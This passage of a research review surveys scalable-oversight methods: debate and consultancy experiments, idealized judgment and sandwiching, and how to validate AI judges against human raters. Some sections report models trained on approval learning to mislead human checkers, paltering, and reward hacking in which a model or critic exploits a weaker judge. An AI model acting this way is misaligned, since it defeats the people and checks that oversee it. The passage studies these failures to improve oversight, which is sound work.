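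Two later studies recorded what people believed before and after reading the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked about COVID-19 claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

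| Correct answers by human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both studies, while consultancy did not. The larger gain is less impressive because the judges who read debates about unfamiliar science started ten points below those who saw consultancy, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply that 92 judges read these debates, so the margin of error on their final score is about ten points. They improved significantly, but their final score may have been no better than guessing.

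Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judgments held with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments.

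The way arguments are presented also affects human judgments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rewriting one side's arguments to exploit known biases shifted 369 human judges toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the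 judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

### When approval is the training signal

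All of these methods are meant to improve on training a model to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects the people who check the answers. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading comprehension or programming question was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. After training, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that its wrong answers were correct.

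Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since questioned the study's evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They also report that the programming rewards depended on passing the two easiest tests of each problem, not on human approval. The reading comprehension rewards came from other language models, one of them trained on general chat preferences. Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, so they have not refuted the others, but the study is now weak support for a claim about human approval. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

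*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks at subtler effects than outright error. It argues that models become indifferent to the truth when they learn to exploit their reward. The symptoms it lists include empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

In the clearest demonstration since then, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge in place of people. They trained a model to write math solutions that a weaker model would accept, and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct solutions fell. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge to reject solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared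 with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the known answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the known answers.

Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This may matter more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers, developers could not see accuracy start to fall and would not know when to stop training.

The critic's output also had to be limited. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real error clearly. The experiment supports the general concern about approval, since a model trained to satisfy a weaker judge did learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. It remains unknown how quickly the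 same would happen with human judges.

### Idealized judgment

If people's actual approval is a poor standard, a specification could instead appeal to what they would conclude with more time and knowledge, although nobody can observe this idealized judgment. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a supervisor's immediate, superficial wishes and the "extrapolated volition" that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004.

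Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory partly idealizes human judgment. It covers problems whose solutions people could verify through extremely long reflection, and it defines the correct answer as the one they would reach by going through every step. The theory assumes people have all the time they need, but not that they know more or judge each step better than they actually do.

Sandwiching compares the answers that non-experts reach using an oversight method with the answers of experts. An expert's answer is some evidence of what a non-expert would conclude after years of study. If lay people who judge debates about drug interactions reach the same answers as pharmacists, the method has made up for some of the knowledge they lack. Researchers can then repeat the test with harder questions and stronger models to see whether the method keeps working as the gap between the judges and the models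 widens.

The evidence is weaker where experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about chatbot replies. A lay person who studied psychiatry might come to agree with any of them, depending on who taught the course, so matching one psychiatrist would not show what an ideally informed person would think. Sandwiching also covers only questions that experts can already answer. Success makes it more plausible that a method will work beyond expert knowledge, but an AI system with more knowledge than the experts could give mistaken or deceptive answers that no such test has included.

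Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data. This goes further than sandwiching because the reference is the projects' actual results rather than what experts believe.

Even experts might have remained wrong if given more time and existing knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. An idealized physicist of 1880 with unlimited time but no new experiments could well have kept believing in the ether. If "more knowledge" includes the results of experiments that nobody has done, idealized judgment on a factual question is nearly the same as the truth, and just as hard to obtain.

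When no expert knows the answer to a question, several may still know parts of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say that it is not a heart condition. With enough such exclusions, evaluators can measure an AI system's accuracy without knowing any patient's diagnosis. Suppose each case has five possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, each with equal probability. A wrong answer from the AI will then match the excluded diagnosis a quarter of the time. If the specialists' exclusions match 5% of the AI's answers, its error rate is about 20%. The method works only if the specialists are right about their own fields, and it does not identify most of the wrong answers.

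Researchers can also check whether people come to agree as they get more time and information. If panels that start with opposing views end up agreeing, their agreement is some evidence of what idealized judgment would be, though weaker evidence if they all consulted the same AI system.

People may never agree on questions of value. Two people could know exactly how a chatbot affects suicidal users by reminding them that it is not a professional, and still disagree about how to weigh honesty against comfort. A specification based on idealized judgment would then have to state whose judgment to use.

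## AI judges in place of human raters

Every oversight method above needs people to judge something, and people are slow and expensive. If three people rated ten chatbots' answers to 2,000 requests, at two minutes per rating, the work would take 2,000 hours, and each new version of a chatbot would require more ratings. An AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of human raters, does the same job much faster and without fatigue. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe AI judges as pivotal in work that people used to do, such as labeling datasets and scoring benchmarks.

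An AI judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. GPT-4o could reject crudely edited images but missed subtler edits, and the best model in TASTE matched researchers' preferences on only 60% of pairs. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to requests in their own field. AI judges of the time agreed with the experts on 68% of choices in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

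A model's judgments can also change with its settings. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates and three AI models whether answers to math problems were correct. When the models saw only the answer and had to respond immediately, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 84% for the students, and their average kappa with the students was 0.065. When they could first write brief reasoning, they were right 85% of the time and kappa rose to 0.481. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* (2025) that scores can change even when the settings stay the same. A validation therefore applies only to the model, prompt and way of answering that were tested, and it should include repeated runs.

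Validation also requires a human reference, and the people who supply it disagree among themselves.

### Why pooled labels favor the judge

Researchers usually combine the human ratings of each item into one label, such as the median, and measure how well the AI judge matches it. They then compare that figure with how well the raters match one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) objects that these are different tasks. Combining the ratings removes much of the raters' individual error, so the judge is measured against a less noisy standard than the raters are.

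Suppose six people and an AI judge check answers for mistakes. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of the answers (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of five people is right 94% of the time, so the judge will agree with that majority on about 77%. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the judge seem more than eight percentage points better than people, but the sixth person would also agree with the same majority on about 77%, because the judge and the people are equally accurate.

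He and colleagues therefore hold out each rater in turn and compare that person with the median of the others. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α, in a version for ordered ratings, and calculate two gaps:

raw gap = α(raters with one another) − α(judge with the median of all raters)

matched gap = α(held-out raters with the median of the others) − α(judge with the median of all raters)

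A positive gap means that people did better than the judge.

They applied this to three existing sets of ratings about software. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of code. In the second, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change) explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. For each set, the table shows the AI judge that the original study found best: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

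| Ratings | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the others | AI judge with all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
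| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the usual comparison makes the AI judge look better than people, but a held-out rater outperforms the judge in every row. The judge's shortfall is not statistically significant for readability and is only 0.03 for explaining why a change was made. The other seven shortfalls are larger and significant.

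The matched comparison still slightly favors the judge, because it compares the judge with the median of all the raters but a held-out person with the median of one fewer. For code summaries, it compares a held-out person with only two others, whose average is not much more reliable than a single rating. The judges fell well short of the held-out raters on code summaries despite this advantage, which makes that result more convincing.

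### Items that divide people

Elangovan et al. had already recommended reporting scores separately by level of human agreement. He et al. reported scores this way and added the held-out baseline within each group. A code summary had high consensus if all three raters gave it the same score and low consensus if all three scores differed. For commit messages, high consensus meant six identical scores, and low consensus meant that the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Only 8.5% of the messages received six identical scores for how well they described what had changed, and 45% fell in the low-consensus group.

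On summaries with low consensus about content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a held-out person's agreement with the others was about zero. The model seems to do best where people struggle, and here it still leads when compared with the matched baseline.

However, these summaries are in the group because their raters disagreed. Suppose two people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and a researcher keeps only the questions on which they differ. Their agreement on those questions is 0%. A third person must agree with exactly one of them on each question, so that person's agreement with the two averages 50%. The third person therefore appears far more reliable than the original two, even with no more skill.

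To see whether this explained the model's lead, He and colleagues held out one of the three raters and scored that person as if they were the AI judge, using only the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The person led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by 0.26 and 0.30. The model's lead is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

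The commit messages had six raters each, which allowed a cleaner check. Three raters' scores determined which messages were contested, and the other three supplied both the pooled label and the human baseline. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 ways to split the raters. On contested ratings of why a change was made, GPT-4 led people by 0.24 in the usual comparison, by 0.06 against held-out raters, and by 0.03 with the split panel. When the researchers compared it with individual raters instead of a pooled label, it had a small but significant lead of 0.07.

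### Newer models and a single score

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found no consistent gain over the older judges. Each did better than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. All three scored higher than GPT-4 on what had changed in a commit (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41), but lower than the original judge on why it had changed (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75). They also scored lower on readability, with 0.17 to 0.19 against 0.28 for Mistral Large.

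Newer models may still understand code at least as well as older ones. The readability reference came from nine students who agreed with one another at only 0.23, so a model with better judgment than theirs could easily get a lower score. The researchers also reused prompts that others had written for older models. CodeVisionary, a method in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 on readability, above the held-out baseline of 0.40, but it scored 0.02 on the fluency of Java summaries.

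The paper proposes *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA) to rank judges with one number. HCA is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge that agrees with people as much as they agree with each other. For each item, H is the average difference between two people's scores, J is the average difference between the judge's score and a person's, and R is the average difference between a random scorer's score and a person's, where the random scorer uses each score as often as people do overall. The item's weight, w, is R − H, or zero if that is negative.

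HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

In the paper's example, three people rate three items from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common in the dataset as a whole. They all give the first item a 5, so H is 0 and R is 2. They give the second item 4, 4 and 3, so H is 0.67 and R is 1.33. The third item gets 1, 3 and 5. People differ more on it than random scores would, so it has no weight. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 is off by 1 on the first and by 0.33 on average on the second:

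HCA = (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) ≈ 0.60

HCA mostly measures how a judge does on items that people agree about. Low-consensus messages account for half of the ratings of why a change was made but only 17% of the weight. A developer who plans to use the judge on contested material would also need the separate results for low-consensus items. A score above 1 does not mean that the judge is better than people, because HCA compares the judge with individual ratings. The ceiling formula for image metrics has the same weakness.

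Other recent validations mix fair and unfair comparisons. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scored its AI judges against labels pooled from five experts, an easier target than the one it set for the experts, who were scored against one another. Even so, on validity, one of its three criteria, the judge's kappa of 0.82 only equaled the lowest figure for any two experts (0.82 to 0.91). The paper also reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and individual experts. These better support its conclusion that the judges are comparable to people, since kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across the criteria.

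Matching human raters is also a weak test of an AI judge when the raters often disagree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people decided whether chatbots had held their position or given in, and their kappa was 0.395. The AI judge's kappa with people was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but the comparison covers only 30 answers, so each kappa could easily be off by 0.3.

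### When several answers are defensible

A held-out baseline makes the comparison fairer, but it still treats each rater's answer as that person's whole opinion. A rater may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible labels for a comment, depending on how they interpret the comment or the instructions. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when such a rater must choose one answer. They distinguish this forced choice from the *response set*, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

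Suppose people and two AI judges rate one comment as "toxic" or "not toxic", and each judge is run many times to measure how often it gives each answer. When they have to choose, people who find both answers defensible pick each half the time, while judge A always picks "toxic".

| | Only "toxic" defensible | Only "not toxic" defensible | Both defensible | "Toxic" when forced to choose | "Toxic" in the response set |
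|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Only judge B matches people perfectly on forced choices, but judge A finds the same labels reasonable as people do and differs only in how it breaks ties. If a moderator removes every comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, ratings from people or judge A would lead the moderator to remove this one, while judge B's would lead the moderator to leave it up. A developer who validated the judges with forced choices would therefore choose judge B, the wrong judge for this task.

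Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the mistake. Guerdan and colleagues proved that infinitely many patterns of response sets can produce the same forced choices, unless the form gives raters an option for every case. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option would be enough, provided the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

The final version of the paper reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, validation with forced choices selected judges that performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The researchers had people's forced choices but not their response sets, so they simulated the response sets under a range of assumptions. They based that range on the AI judges, which they could ask for both kinds of answer. The judges varied widely in how they handled ties. When a judge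 had called a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

There is therefore direct evidence that judges break ties differently, but the size of the resulting loss depends on how people break theirs. Developers can estimate this from a small sample. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items, then using the results to adjust the remaining forced choices, worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

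### The alternative annotator test

Measures of agreement do not say when a judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon and colleagues propose a test that gives a yes or no, the *alternative annotator test*. It needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, score both that person and the AI judge by how well they match the remaining people.
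2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost and effort of human annotation. If the test succeeds, the judge wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

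Because the judge and the left-out person face the same remaining people, the test avoids the pooled-label problem. The statistic in step 3 is

t = (ρ_h − ρ_f − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two results on each item.

Suppose the judge and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 items, the judge does better on 8, and the annotator does better on 12. Then ρ_f is 0.88 and ρ_h is 0.92. The judge wins if ε is 0.15 (t ≈ −2.5), even though the annotator did better more often, but not if ε is 0 (t ≈ 0.9). ε should therefore be set like the bound in an equivalence test, based on the harm that extra errors would do and not just on the money saved.

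The test has a more serious weakness when harms are rare. Suppose three people check 100 chatbot answers and all flag the same four as unsafe, while an AI judge approves everything. The judge ties with each person on 96 items and loses on four. With ε at 0.15, t is about −5.6, so the judge would beat all three people and pass despite missing every unsafe answer. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which anyone screening for rare harms should use. They also suggest requiring a judge to beat more than half of the annotators in high-stakes uses.

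In their own experiments, with six models and four ways of prompting them, at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets. That is encouraging for anyone who can search for a good combination, but trying more combinations also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of student answers. Some combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, although only 42% of the 5,787 combinations did. If all of the roughly 56 combinations per criterion were inadequate but each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The 42% pass rate is far too high for luck alone, but a developer who picks the best combination should still test it again on new items.

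The design of the human study also limits how a judge can be tested. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs, too few to test the judge against any one of them. The paper instead reports the average of ρ_f across annotators, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing judges. This average includes ties, so a high value doesn't mean that the judge usually did better than the annotators. In the example above, ρ_f was 0.88, but the judge did strictly better on only 8% of the items.

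*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which annotators do not share enough items. It replaces one human annotation with the AI judge's and checks whether agreement within the panel is preserved. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset. One set of items had known answers, and people were right 94% of the time on average. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate judges when people are accurate. According to the paper, a pass means less when people agree poorly, and most real datasets have no known answers.

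### Predicting how far people disagree

An AI judge can match every majority label without showing how divided people were, but models' labels do reflect some of that disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three human coders per text, using two coders to determine whether the text divided people and the third as the reference. The models agreed with the third coder much less often when the other two had disagreed, and they disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. The paper infers that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions.

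The fall in agreement is weak evidence for that, because bad judges would show it too. When two coders give different yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them matches the third coder, so human coders average 50% agreement on these texts. Disagreement among models is more useful, because a developer could run several models and send the items they label differently to human raters.

However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues that correlated errors undermine panels of AI judges. If nine equally accurate judges had errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.44, averaging their scores would reduce error only about as much as averaging the scores of two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2). Such a panel could agree unanimously on an item that people disagree about.

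A single model can also express doubt if it is allowed to give an uncommitted answer. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models and people choose one of two positions or remain uncommitted. For most models, disagreements with a person were usually cases where the model remained uncommitted and the person took a side. Models hesitated on the same aspects of legal philosophy as people did. A model's hesitation suggests that a question is difficult, but it does not predict whether people would split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

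A developer who needs to know how human raters split should have the judge estimate the percentages and score those estimates directly. A second human panel provides a reference for how accurate the estimates could be, as it did for ChaosNLI.

### Grading compliance with published rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. When a rule depends on how a sensible person would react, an AI judge grading compliance has to estimate that reaction itself.

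Suppose a rule requires that replies about medicines satisfy a sensible pharmacist. One AI judge passes a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen because it said "for most people", and another fails it because the chatbot never asked about kidney disease. One of the judges may be wrong, or the rule may allow both verdicts, and adding a third judge would not show which is the case. The developer could instead ask each judge to list every verdict it considers defensible. If each judge lists both "pass" and "fail", the rule is probably unclear, and whoever wrote it needs to state whether a general caveat is enough.

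Narrower questions can also reduce disagreement. In the human study for *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 62% of overall comparisons (246 of 396) but on 92% of comparisons of a single attribute (1,003 of 1,087). The researchers had classed most of the cases as disagreements, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary answers. The gap still suggests that people often see the same qualities in an answer but weigh them differently. A rule that an answer must ask about kidney disease would be easier to grade than a rule that a pharmacist must approve of the answer.

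*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, uses an AI judge to check each reply for a specific violation. Two people labeled each of 90 replies and agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. The AI judge's kappa with individual people was within 0.05 of that. The comparison is fair because both kappas measure agreement with one person's labels rather than a pooled label. But with only 90 replies, the human kappa has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the judge could still be noticeably worse than a person.

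To validate an AI judge on the broader rule, researchers have to decide whose reactions count. If the rule is about how users will feel, a panel of users is the right reference. If "sensible" sets a standard that actual users may fall short of, as "reasonable" does in the courts, an AI judge could score well against a poll by repeating a common mistake. Instead, the people responsible for the rule would have to decide a sample of cases and write down their reasons. Researchers could then test the AI judge on those decisions, holding out one of the human decision-makers each time as the baseline.
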